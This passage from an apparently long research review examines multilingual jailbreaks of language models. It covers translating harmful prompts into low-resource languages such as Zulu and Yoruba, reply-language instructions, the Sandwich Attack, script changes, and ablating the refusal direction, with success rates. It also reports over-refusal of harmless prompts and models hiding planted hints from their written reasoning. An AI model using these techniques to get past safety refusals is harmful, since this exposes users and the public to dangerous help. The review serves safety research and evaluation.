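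*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) varies the languages of the instruction, the content and the reply independently, again on ordinary tasks. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used harmful questions, varied the question and reply languages independently, and included a neutral control instruction. Nawal and colleagues' English instruction is a good substitute for a neutral one for some purposes, but it still names a language.

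### What can mislead

Translation can change a question's meaning. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) note that some translated safety datasets lose the harmful intent of the original. A model that answers a question altered in this way may have done nothing wrong, but a judge may still record a jailbreak if it compares the answer with the English original or checks only for a refusal.

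One way to measure this is to translate the requests back into English before testing them. When Nawal and colleagues did this with the closed-weight models, the models fetched the page 39.1% of the time for the original English requests, 73.3% for the Igbo translations, and 50.0% for the Igbo translations turned back into English. About a third of the increase therefore remained when the requests were back in English, and probably came from changes in wording. The second translation can introduce its own errors, so this third is only a rough estimate.

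The judge, GPT-4o, may also be weaker in some languages. Nawal and colleagues had native speakers score 400 replies each in English, Chinese and Hindi, and the scores were identical to GPT-4o's 85%, 81% and 78% of the time. No native speaker checked the Igbo replies. When the researchers translated 163 of these into English and had GPT-4o score them again, the share rated harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1%. Either the judge had missed harm in Igbo or the translation had made the replies seem more harmful. The same kind of check made little difference to the main comparison of reply instructions in the closed-weight models, where the increase was 7.1 points before translation and 6.0 after.

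Incoherent answers cause the opposite problem, since a model that can't write usable Igbo may look safe. The risk is greater in low-resource languages, where answers tend to be less relevant and complete (the "relevance curse"). Nawal and colleagues audited the non-harmful answers from four small open models told to write in Igbo. Only 8.9% were refusals, while 69.6% were generic, confused or garbled. The audit was automated and no human checked it, but the gap between the two figures is wide.

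A study that counts every non-refusal as harmful makes the reverse mistake, which can change its result. When Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with both question and answer in Base64, 3% of replies were harmful, 6% were refusals and 91% were unclear, mostly because the model couldn't follow the encoding. The attack success rate is 3% if only harmful replies count, but 94% if every non-refusal does. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which covers ten languages, avoids this problem by recording separately whether a reply is acceptable and whether it is a refusal.

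Models don't always reply in the expected language either. Small open models usually answer a plain question in the language of the question, but when Nawal and colleagues gave theirs a translated request with an English page and system prompt, more than half of the answers came back in English. Discarding replies in the wrong language can bias the result. If a model tends to refuse in English whatever the instruction, discarding its English replies removes most of its refusals and makes the instruction appear far more effective at weakening them than it was. Nawal and colleagues kept such replies in their assigned condition. But their language detector couldn't identify Igbo, so for that language they know only that a reply wasn't in English.

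Finally, a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Wei and colleagues set this randomness to zero. After fixing a typo, they reran every Base64 condition on the GPT models, and no count changed by more than one prompt. A change of that size matters little for a result of 11 out of 32, but more for a result of two or three. Changing either the second or the third row of their results by one prompt would move the predicted rate for GPT-4 from 0.18 to somewhere between 0.09 and 0.25. Repeating each prompt several times would measure this variation, but only a larger set of prompts can show whether a result holds for harmful questions in general.

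## Experiments that change the language and add no instruction

Translating a harmful question and adding nothing else is the most direct way to measure the effect of the language itself, which is the term b in the regression. Researchers have run this test many times since 2023, and their results differ a good deal, partly because they disagree about how to count replies that are neither refusals nor answers.

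### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used English benchmark, into 12 languages. They sent each version to the June 2023 release of GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand. The table gives the results for English and seven of the languages. Yong and colleagues classify the last four as low-resource.

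| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

Translating prompts into Zulu multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by more than 100 (b is about 4.8), although the English rate rests on only five successful prompts. The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of questions that got a harmful answer in at least one of four low-resource languages, and the rate for any single language was at most 53%.

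GPT-4 refused least often in Hmong, but it gave fewer harmful answers in Hmong than in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Two thirds of its Hmong replies were unclear. In the languages with many unclear replies, GPT-4 often named the language of the message or translated it into English without being asked to, instead of answering it. A model may treat a message in a language that is rare in its training data as a request to explain what the message means. So leaving out the instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the message as a question to answer.

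Other unclear replies were misunderstandings. When prompted to release a virus, GPT-4 explained what a virus is, and in a request for hacking code, it interpreted "script" as a play. Many other answers were coherent and harmful, so Yong and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was proficient enough in these languages to be dangerous in them. The answers were still less detailed than those it gave to an English role-play jailbreak.

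Yong and colleagues also tested the two English jailbreaks on which Wei and colleagues based the idea of competing objectives. Telling the model to start with a compliant opening worked on 2.5% of the prompts, and telling it not to use common refusal phrases worked on 11.9%. Both rates were far below the rate for Zulu. But OpenAI may already have trained GPT-4 against these jailbreaks, as Yong and colleagues point out, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two causes would rank in a model without that training.

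### When lost refusals are not harmful answers

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, checked the translations. Every model had the same English system prompt, which told it to be helpful, harmless and honest. The table counts replies out of 100.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful in English | Harmful in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
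|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Llama stopped refusing 93 of the 100 prompts when the language changed, but it gave harmful answers to only 12 of them. Qwen gave no more harmful answers in Somali than in English, and Aya gave fewer. Even these counts overstate the harm. Dahir read the 30 Somali replies that the judge had labelled harmful and found only nine coherent passages mainly in Somali, all from Gemma.

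Dahir then gave the models 50 harmless Somali prompts. Gemma answered 32% of them helpfully, and none of the other three models did so for more than 2%. Aya refused 34% of the harmless prompts but only 5% of the harmful ones. The two sets contain different prompts, but a model that refuses harmless prompts more often than harmful ones is hardly responding to harm. Gemma's results are the best evidence here of a real language effect, because it is the only one of the four that can roughly converse in Somali. It gave 40 fewer refusals and ten more harmful answers.

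*Minionese* used 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by the amount of training text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate rose from about 8% in the tier with the most text, which includes English, Spanish and Chinese, to over 70% in the two tiers with the least. It reached 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. Rates also varied widely within tiers. In Hindi, which is in the third tier, Llama's rate was 15%.

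That study counts any reply that the judge model did not label a refusal as a "success". The researchers first removed replies that were in the wrong language, contained garbled characters or were very short, but a fluent-looking reply that made no sense could still pass, and nearly all replies did. Since Dahir found 81 of Llama's 100 Somali replies unclear, many of the Yoruba successes are probably confused text as well. The figures therefore measure the loss of refusals reasonably well, but they are a poor measure of how much harmful help a user would get.

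Two further tests in the same study show that refusals can weaken without a change of language. In one, the researchers translated each prompt into the target language, back into English and then into the target language again. The success rate rose from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama, and from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya-Expanse-8B. The language was the same before and after, so the increase must come from the wording that machine translation produces. Nawal and colleagues' test with back-translated Igbo requests also suggested that this wording can affect results.

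In the other test, the researchers kept the language and changed the script, for instance by spelling out Chinese or Korean in Latin letters. Llama's success rates were 97% for Chinese and 99% for Korean. Chinese is one of the best-covered languages there is, so a gap in safety training can evidently concern the written form of a text as well as its language. (Confused replies count as successes here too.)

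### Commercial models

Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a much larger model, GPT-5.2, a predecessor of OpenAI's current models. They gave it 4,900 unfinished sentences in English and in Swahili, with openings like "A [member of some group] tends to", to complete in under 30 tokens. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English sentences and none of the Swahili ones. Of the refused sentences, 104 concerned race or ethnicity, and the model refused 17.8% of the sentences about a "Black person".

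None of the sentences asked for anything harmful, so the 169 refusals are over-refusals, and a Swahili speaker was better off without them. They are still informative because the task was the same in both languages. Zhang and colleagues infer that GPT-5.2 reacts to particular English wording rather than to meaning when it refuses. Mismatched generalization would predict this for overcautious habits as well as useful ones, because the model would learn both from mostly English examples. However, native speakers found errors throughout the machine translations, including an invented word for "Sikh", and these errors may have removed some of the triggers. The finding is also specific to one model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash refused nothing in either language.

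For openly harmful requests, language seems to affect commercial models less than it did in 2023. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven such models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They used 47 harmful questions from MultiJail, the set translated by Deng and colleagues, keeping only questions that came through machine translation well. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the questions in any language, peaking at 17.4% in isiZulu. Language affected how often replies were irrelevant or nonsensical, but its effect on harmful answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

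Language may still have had an effect. The p-value means that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 9% of the time, and English had the lowest harmful rate in every model. A test with 47 questions could easily miss a modest effect, though not one as large as GPT-4's in Zulu.

Marx and Dunaiski did find a significant language effect in conversations of several turns, but English mostly produced more harmful replies than the other languages. They translated 55 conversations and sent them to the models line by line. The English versions produced harmful replies in 72.7% of cases, the Afrikaans ones in 69.4%, Kiswahili in 62.3%, isiZulu in 49.1% and isiXhosa in 45.7%. The conversations came from a collection of jailbreaks that had already worked in English, which gives English an advantage. Marx and Dunaiski blame poor translation for the low isiXhosa and isiZulu rates.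 When native speakers corrected the opening prompt and adapted the rest to the model's replies, the rates rose to 58.0% in isiXhosa, 61.7% in isiZulu and 88.1% in English. Only Afrikaans, at 89.4%, was slightly above English. The native speakers worked with only three of the models and not with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant, so some of the rise may have nothing to do with translation.

A larger, more recent comparison also gives little support to the idea that models generally refuse less outside English. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 768 requests in eight languages to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese. Three quarters of the requests asked for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. The rest did not involve shifting power but resembled requests that models tend to refuse, such as dark fiction or an account of how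 a type of scam works. For each type of request, the average refusal rate across models differed by at most five percentage points between languages.

Within a single model, the differences between languages were larger. For the requests that shifted no power, the odds ratio between a model's most and least refused language was 1.65 times what chance would produce. But the rankings of languages from most to least refused were almost uncorrelated between any two models. If the amount of safety training in each language followed the amount of text on the web, and refusals followed the training, the rankings should have been roughly the same.

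This result may not hold for Zulu or Yoruba, because most of the eight languages tested, such as German, French and Chinese, have plenty of training text. The requests were also mild, and none of those about power involved harmful or illegal means. The judge also counted a reply that failed to engage with the request as a refusal, which is the opposite of the rule in *Minionese*. If a model stopped refusing in Swahili and produced confused text instead, it would look unchanged under Martorell and colleagues' rule and extremely unsafe under the one in *Minionese*.

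### A refusal direction that languages share

Counting replies can't distinguish a model that fails to notice harm in Yoruba from one that notices and answers anyway. For that, researchers look at the model's internal states. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, used a standard method for finding the direction in which those states shift when a model refuses. They recorded the state at a given layer while the model read 128 harmful prompts, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

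$$\mathbf{r}=\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one candidate for each layer and each position near the end of the prompt. To choose between them, the researchers removed each candidate from the model's states and measured how much less likely the model became to start its reply with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry" in English or its counterpart in another language. They kept the candidate that made the biggest difference. Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the state that lies along it:

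$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Here r̂ is the direction scaled to length one. The dot product measures how far the state points in that direction, and the subtraction removes that component. To encourage refusals instead, the researchers added the direction to the states at one layer.

Wang and colleagues tried this in 14 languages. Removing the direction they had found with English prompts made the models comply with far more harmful requests in the other languages too. Directions found in German, Chinese or Thai worked just as well, and compliance generally approached or passed 90%. Before any change, the models refused harmful requests least often in Yoruba. Removing the English direction raised Gemma-2-9B's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance to 28%. In most other languages, adding it lowered compliance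 to zero.

The models therefore don't seem to learn a separate way of refusing for each language. However, the researchers discarded harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse before they computed each direction, so their finding covers only cases where the model does refuse. When it refuses in Thai, it uses much the same internal mechanism as in English. If a harmful Thai prompt doesn't trigger that mechanism, the model may still comply.

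Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker refusals in other languages to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts in the model's internal states. The two kinds of prompt form distinct groups in English, but the groups lie closer together in other languages. The harmful prompts that got past refusal lay between the two groups. Shifting the states of refused prompts towards the states of those that had got past refusal made 20% to 70% of them get past it too, and the reverse shift restored nearly all the refusals.

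They measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares a prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other one. A score near 1 means tight groups that are far apart, and a score near 0 means overlap. English scored highest in all three models they tested, at 0.50 in Llama-3.1-8B. But the scores don't predict in which of the other languages refusals fail. Llama scored 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba, yet it complied with 3.5% of the harmful German prompts and 82.9% of the Yoruba ones. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group isn't far from the harmless one. If so, the silhouette score is a doubtful measure of how far apart the groups are, and the experiments that shifted the states are better evidence.

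### Harm that the model registers but does not refuse

*Minionese* more carefully separates the two steps, recognising harm and refusing. For each language and layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using only the model's internal state. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored at least 0.85 for languages in the top three tiers, but for Yoruba and Zulu, in the bottom tier, scores fell to near 0.5 in the later layers.

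The failures appear to be of two kinds. In the lowest-resource languages, information about the harm is lost. In the third tier, which includes Hindi and Swahili, that information is present but doesn't lead to a refusal. The researchers explain this geometrically. The directions that carry information about harm in these languages are at a wide angle to the English ones, so a harmful prompt moves the model's state too little along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In the bottom tier, the angle is close to 90 degrees.

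However, a probe can find information that the model never uses. The researchers made each harmless prompt by replacing the harmful phrase in a harmful one, so the two sets match in length and structure but differ in vocabulary. A probe could do well by picking up recurring words for weapons or hacking, even if the model hadn't combined those words into anything like "this request is harmful". The Swahili results are a reason for caution, because the probe scores were high, like those for the rest of its tier, but the harmful and harmless prompts were poorly separated by silhouette score in all three models.

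If the probes are right and the model does detect the harm in a Hindi prompt, mismatched generalization is not the only explanation that seems to fit. When a model detects harm and answers anyway, something seems to have outweighed refusal, as we would expect with competing objectives. *Minionese* cites work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that a model can keep its internal signal of harm while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal, so this pattern is not specific to changes of language.

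One result does favour a gap in training. The researchers classified each failure by whether the harm signal was too weak, the refusal signal was suppressed despite an adequate harm signal, or both signals were weak. A competing instruction should produce the second pattern, but no model showed it. Usually both signals were weak, as we would expect if refusal training had never properly connected harm in Hindi to refusing.

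Still, a harmful question is itself a request for an answer, so a model trained to follow instructions tends to respond even with no added instruction. Poor coverage would weaken the refusal, and the model's usual tendency to help would then lead it to answer. On this view, the two explanations describe two parts of the same failure, and the internal evidence from translated questions can't distinguish them. A better test would take the same measurements on an English question with a request to answer in French. If the harm signal stays strong while the refusal signal drops, competition is the more likely cause.

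### Whether more training closes the gap

If refusals fail because safety training left out a language, adding training examples in that language should help. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Language Barrier* and found little improvement.

They began by describing two "curses" of low-resource languages, using GPT-4. The harmfulness curse is that the model gives more harmful answers. Among relevant replies, meaning those that either refused or answered the prompt, between 25% and 38% were harmful in each of the nine low-resource languages they report, such as Hausa, Igbo and Urdu, compared with at most 2% in the high-resource ones. The relevance curse is that fewer replies are relevant. Between 65% and 82% were in the low-resource languages, compared with at least 98% in the others. The relevance curse partly offsets the harmfulness curse. In Kamba, a Kenyan language, 28%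 of the relevant replies were harmful, but only 65% of replies were relevant, so about 18% of all replies were harmful.

Shen and colleagues then trained the base version of Llama-2-7B. They translated the same safety examples into five high-resource and five low-resource languages, so that every language had the same amount of refusal training. The table gives the average harmful rate for each group of languages.

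| Version of Llama-2-7B | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning in all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning cut the harmful rate by 20 percentage points in the high-resource languages and by 9.8 in the low-resource ones. (The paper's text gives the second figure as less than 7%, which doesn't match its table.) The base model was about equally harmful in both groups, with a gap of 3 points, but the gap grew to 13 points after fine-tuning, even though every language received equal training.

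Reinforcement learning did worse still, and Shen and colleagues found a likely reason. The reward model scored the safe reply higher than the harmful one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones. The second figure is no better than chance, so the reward model provided no useful training signal in low-resource languages.

They conclude that pretraining is the real bottleneck, because a model that can barely process Igbo can't learn much from Igbo refusals. They have little direct evidence for this. When they fine-tuned a version of Llama-2 that had received extra multilingual pretraining, the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in the low-resource languages, but it was lower by the same amount in the high-resource ones. Poor machine translation of the training examples could also explain the weak results, since a model can't learn to refuse in Kamba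 from examples that make no sense in Kamba. Krasnodębska and colleagues got better results from multilingual refusal training in 2026, but with European languages that models handle much better.

If the model already understands the question, training may not need examples in every language. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this idea. According to the paper, the early and late layers of a model group prompts by language, while a middle layer groups them by meaning, so the same question in English, Swahili and Bengali produces similar states there. The researchers find the layer that groups prompts most strongly by meaning and train a small classifier on it to label prompts as harmful or harmless. They then train the whole model to use the classifier's label when it writes its reply.

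The method used training data in only English, Chinese and Korean. The average attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 24.7% to 2.8% across ten languages and two sets of harmful prompts. Swahili was the hardest case, where the method could be compared with six ordinary training methods that used the same three languages.

| Swahili prompts | Before training | Best ordinary method | LASA |
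|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 46% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 58% | 23% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail | 56% | 44% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 86% | 56% | 25% |

The ordinary methods also reduced the Swahili rates without any Swahili examples, by more than half on Llama, so refusal training carries over to some extent. LASA carried over further, especially on Qwen, although the best ordinary method was slightly ahead on the Bengali version of HarmBench on both models. LASA lost its advantage when Yang and colleagues attached the classifier to Llama's last layer instead. The average success rate was then 8.0%, compared with 4.4% for the best ordinary method.

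LASA adds no knowledge of Swahili and only strengthens the link between meaning and refusal, so this result supports the explanation that the model detects harm in a poorly covered language but has not learned to refuse in response. The study also supports part of Shen and colleagues' argument. Among Qwen models of different sizes, the classifier recognised harmful Swahili prompts more reliably in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test in Swahili, though the gains shrank as scores rose.

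## Tests that ask for the answer in a particular language

Most experiments with translated questions let the model choose the language of its reply. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 told the model which language to use. Both got harmful answers, but neither shows how many of those answers were due to the language instruction.

### GPT-3.5 Turbo in 121 languages

Puttaparthi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT Reliability Through Multilingual Inquiries*, wrote 30 malicious questions based on a list of US federal crimes. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused all 30 in English. The researchers then ran four tests totaling 7,892 prompts.

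The first test measured whether refusals depend on the language of the question, using the 30 questions in 121 languages. The second measured the effect of mixing languages. It used the 1,681 questions that the model had refused in the first test, with part of each translated back into English and an instruction to answer in the other language. The third measured the effect of a reply-language instruction by leaving the same 1,681 questions unchanged and adding an instruction to answer in a different language, chosen at random. The fourth put refused prompts from the first three tests into English jailbreak templates.

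At least two people checked each reply and gave it one of five labels. TRUE meant that some part of the reply gave practical help with a crime, and FALSE meant a refusal. N/A covered irrelevant or incomprehensible replies. SUSPICIOUS covered relevant replies that gave no practical solution but might contain clues, and NO SUPPORT meant that the model couldn't handle the language.

| Test | Change from the first test | Prompts | TRUE | N/A |
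|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated question | None | 3,630 | 184 (5.07%) | 1,338 (36.86%) |
| Mixed-language question | Part of the question in English, and a reply-language instruction | 1,681 | 54 (3.21%) | 217 (12.91%) |
| Reply in another language | A reply-language instruction | 1,681 | 27 (1.61%) | 617 (36.70%) |

The second test both changes the question's language and adds an instruction, so its 54 harmful answers could be due to either. The third test leaves the question unchanged, so it comes much closer to isolating the instruction's effect, but it has no proper baseline.

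The third test's 1.61% isn't comparable with the first test's 5.07%, because Puttaparthi and colleagues had already removed every question that the model answered. They expected a rate close to zero if their changes had no effect, since the model had refused all the remaining questions before. But a model that refuses a question once may answer it the next time. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each question in a tenth of the set and never answers the rest. In the first run, it would answer 2% of the questions. The questions it sometimes answers would then make up about 8% of those it refused, and in a second run with no changes it would answer a fifth of these, or about 1.6% of the refused questions. For 1,681 questions, that is about 27, the same number as in the third test.

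The 20% is invented, but refusals do vary between runs of the same prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the amount of randomness. A judge labelled each reply a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one label. Even with the randomness set to zero, 5% to 12% did, although the judge caused some of those changes. Labels varied less for prompts with obviously harmful words, so replies to blunt questions about crimes may also vary less. Still, the 27 harmful answers that Puttaparthi and colleagues found would stand out from chance only if a plain rerun gave about 14 or fewer.

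The instruction had a much larger effect on whether replies made sense. The model had refused all 1,681 questions intelligibly without the instruction, but 617 of its replies with it were irrelevant or incomprehensible (N/A). Puttaparthi and colleagues say that the instruction made the prompts harder to understand, but it seems more likely that the model had trouble writing the replies. The randomly chosen languages could include ones like Divehi and Ganda, in which nearly every reply in the first test had been N/A. In the second test, the model only had to reply in languages in which it had already managed a refusal, and far fewer replies were N/A. The difference in N/A replies also accounts for some of the difference in harmful answers. Without the N/A replies, the rates of harmful answers are 3.7% for the second test and 2.5% for the third.

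The third test also provides little evidence about the case that matters most for competing objectives, an English question with an answer requested in another language. Only 30 of the 1,681 questions were in English, and they produced at most two harmful answers. Puttaparthi and colleagues requested each reply language only about 14 times, which is too few to tell whether the choice of language matters. They conclude that it hardly does, because no requested language produced more than two harmful answers.

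The fourth test allows another rough comparison. The researchers put 300 refused prompts from each earlier test into the templates. The model then gave harmful answers to 25.67% of the plain translated questions, 20.00% of the mixed-language ones and 17.67% of those with an instruction to reply in another language. The rate was therefore 8 points lower with the instruction than with plain translation. However, the model had refused the last group's questions in both the first and third tests, which would have removed more of the questions it sometimes answers.

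### Several questions in several languages

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2024), in *Sandwich Attack*, put a harmful question among harmless ones in different languages. They told the model that its main task was to answer each question in the language of that question. They tried 50 harmful questions on six models, including Google's Bard, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and reported that the attack's overall success rate was above 50% for the models other than Claude. Claude gave the largest number of safe answers.

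Before this, they had asked Bard one question about explosives in five languages, without the additions, and Bard refused in all five. That seems to rule out the simplest form of mismatched generalization, in which the model can't recognise a harmful question in those languages. But it was only one question, and about as obviously harmful as a question can be. When they asked milder questions about privacy, also without the additions, Bard gave some harmful answers, mostly in one of the five languages. They then used that language for the harmful questions in the main test on Bard, so some of those questions might have succeeded without the additions.

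The full prompt also differed from a harmful question asked alone in several ways at once: it had more questions, more languages and an extra instruction, and the harmful question was in a different position. Upadhayay and Behzadan also adjusted the prompt for each model, and for some requests they added a false claim that the law allowed an answer.

Extra questions can affect refusals even when everything is in one language. In Wei and colleagues' test with the couplet about ducks, an irrelevant task was enough to get harmful answers from GPT-4. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found the opposite effect in nine commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking a harmless factual question first made every model less likely to comply with a request for a negative opinion about real institutions, by 4 to 35 percentage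 points. Jordan's harmless question came in an earlier message and the requests were mild, so the result may not apply to a prompt like Upadhayay and Behzadan's, but it shows that the direction of the effect is hard to guess.

Upadhayay and Behzadan describe a pattern that bears more directly on the reply-language instruction. With an early version of the prompt, Llama-2-70B-Chat often opened in English by promising answers in the requested languages. It answered the harmless questions in those languages but declined the harmful one, even though it had promised to help and was following the reply-language instruction. They don't give a rate.

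They also noticed that models refused more when the prompt contained some English. In one example, Claude 3 Opus declined a harmful question when the system prompt was in English but answered it when the prompt was in German. If that holds beyond a few examples, the language of a developer's instruction can affect whether a model refuses, as well as what the instruction asks for.

### What a model's stated priority proves

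Upadhayay and Behzadan explain their results by analogy with the attentional blink, in which a person who has just noticed one thing briefly fails to notice another. On their account, the model concentrates on its main task and overlooks the harm in one of the questions. To check this, they asked models what their primary focus had been, and in most cases the reply was that it had been answering each question in the language it was asked in.

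This is very weak evidence. The prompt had just told the models that this task was their main one, so their answers could have been repeating the prompt. The task also includes answering the harmful question, so naming it doesn't show that the choice of language took priority over noticing the harm. Upadhayay and Behzadan also don't report the models' answers after refusals. If a model gives the same priority in its answer whether it refuses or complies, that priority can't explain why it did one rather than the other.

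*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on work by the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who separated people's reports of what they attended to during a task from their explanations of why they made a decision. People can correctly report what they attended to and still be wrong about why they made a decision. Likewise, a model could correctly report that its prompt contained an instruction about languages, but we couldn't infer from that report whether the instruction had changed its answer.

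Some evidence suggests that models can report on their own decisions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes experiments that trained models to give random weights to the attributes of a choice, then asked them for those weights in a separate conversation. The correlation between the stated and actual weights was about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the models may have learned the weights as facts about themselves during training, without observing any decision. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. In one line of work, researchers planted hints in prompts, and the models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time.

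Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a way to tell accurate self-reports from inaccurate ones without trusting the model's own account. In models whose reports were accurate, the internal parts that mattered for the decision overlapped more with those that mattered for the report. They showed this only for preferences the models had learned in a controlled setting, and nobody appears to have tried the method on refusals in several languages.

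A simpler check is to change the supposed cause. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) does this for refusals by comparing a model's explanation with what happens when the system prompt is changed. Upadhayay and Behzadan could have removed the sentence about the main task, kept the rest of the prompt and counted the refusals again. If the number went up, the sentence had been weakening refusals, regardless of the model's explanation of its priorities.

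### What a neutral instruction would have added

Puttaparthi and colleagues' third test would have needed only three more runs of the same 1,681 questions as controls: one unchanged, one with a neutral instruction about layout, and one with an instruction to reply in the question's own language. If the layout instruction had also produced about 27 harmful answers, there would be no reason to attribute the test's harmful answers to the change of reply language.

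The neutral instruction would also have to ask for an answer, because an instruction to reply in a given language does. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that several open models refused more often to judge whether a text was offensive when the prompt didn't force them to answer. Telling a model to "answer in Finnish" might therefore reduce refusals because of the word "answer". A control instruction that only mentioned layout wouldn't account for this effect.

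A researcher can detect quite small effects if the two instructions being compared are closely matched. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested whether models refuse more when the prompt contains signs of a test. A line that suggested an evaluation log raised refusals of harmful prompts by an average of 4.6 percentage points compared with a line that suggested a monitoring log. The increase appeared in all 24 combinations of model and language.

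Upadhayay and Behzadan's prompt has more parts, so testing them separately would take more steps. They could have started with the harmful and harmless questions all in one language, in the same order as before, then translated them, then added the instruction about replies, measuring the success rate at each step. Their results show that the combination works, which is mainly useful to people attacking or defending a model.

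### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rerun either set of prompts. Upadhayay and Behzadan wrote in 2024 that earlier multilingual jailbreaks, including those of Puttaparthi and colleagues, had stopped working, but they gave no figures.

The web-page experiment by Nawal and colleagues is the closest thing to a retest, and it avoids the baseline problem because it compares two reply-language instructions. For the four closed-weight models, the increase in harmful answers was 7.1 percentage points when GPT-4o scored the answers and still 5.4 when GPT-5.5 scored the same ones.

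Of the answers that became harmful, 52% had been refusals when the instruction named English. The rest had been harmless for some other reason, so a loss of refusals explains only part of the increase. In Swahili, GPT-4.1's share of harmful answers fell by 21.7 points, while the other three models' shares rose. Claude Sonnet 4 fetched the page and gave a scorable answer 149 times when told to write in English, but only 74 times when told to write in Igbo. It saw the instruction before deciding whether to fetch the page, so naming Igbo may have affected Claude mainly before it wrote any answer.

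These models are from 2025, and a small effect may be harder to detect in some later ones. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the maximum safety score of 1.00, both in English and across four languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Nawal and colleagues also tested, scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across the four. *AIR-BENCH Live* does not report a reply-language instruction in any of these prompts. If a model refuses nearly everything in a benchmark, such an instruction could weaken its refusals slightly without changing the score.

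A retest on such models would need requests that they sometimes answer. Jordan found such requests by keeping only those that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. Jordan then remeasured the baseline instead of assuming it was zero, and found that Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time.

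## Requests to translate harmful text that the user supplies

A user who pastes in a racist leaflet and asks for it in Chinese wants a routine service rather than information. If competing objectives explain why refusals fail, we would expect models to be especially likely to comply with such requests, because a refusal in any language leaves the task undone. Chu and colleagues tested these requests on nine models and found that translation produced harmful output more often than any of the other eight tasks they tried. It is less clear how far this result supports the competing-objectives explanation, and people disagree about whether a model should refuse these requests at all.

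### Nine tasks on the same passages

Chu and colleagues used an uncensored model, one that complies with any request, to write the harmful texts. It answered 500 questions, 50 in each of ten categories, five times each. Of the 2,500 answers, the researchers kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier of harmful text, flagged. Two people checked 400 of these and agreed that all were harmful. Models might respond differently to text written by people, so the researchers also compared 184 real posts from the forum 4chan with machine-written versions of the same posts. The nine models produced harmful replies about equally often for both.

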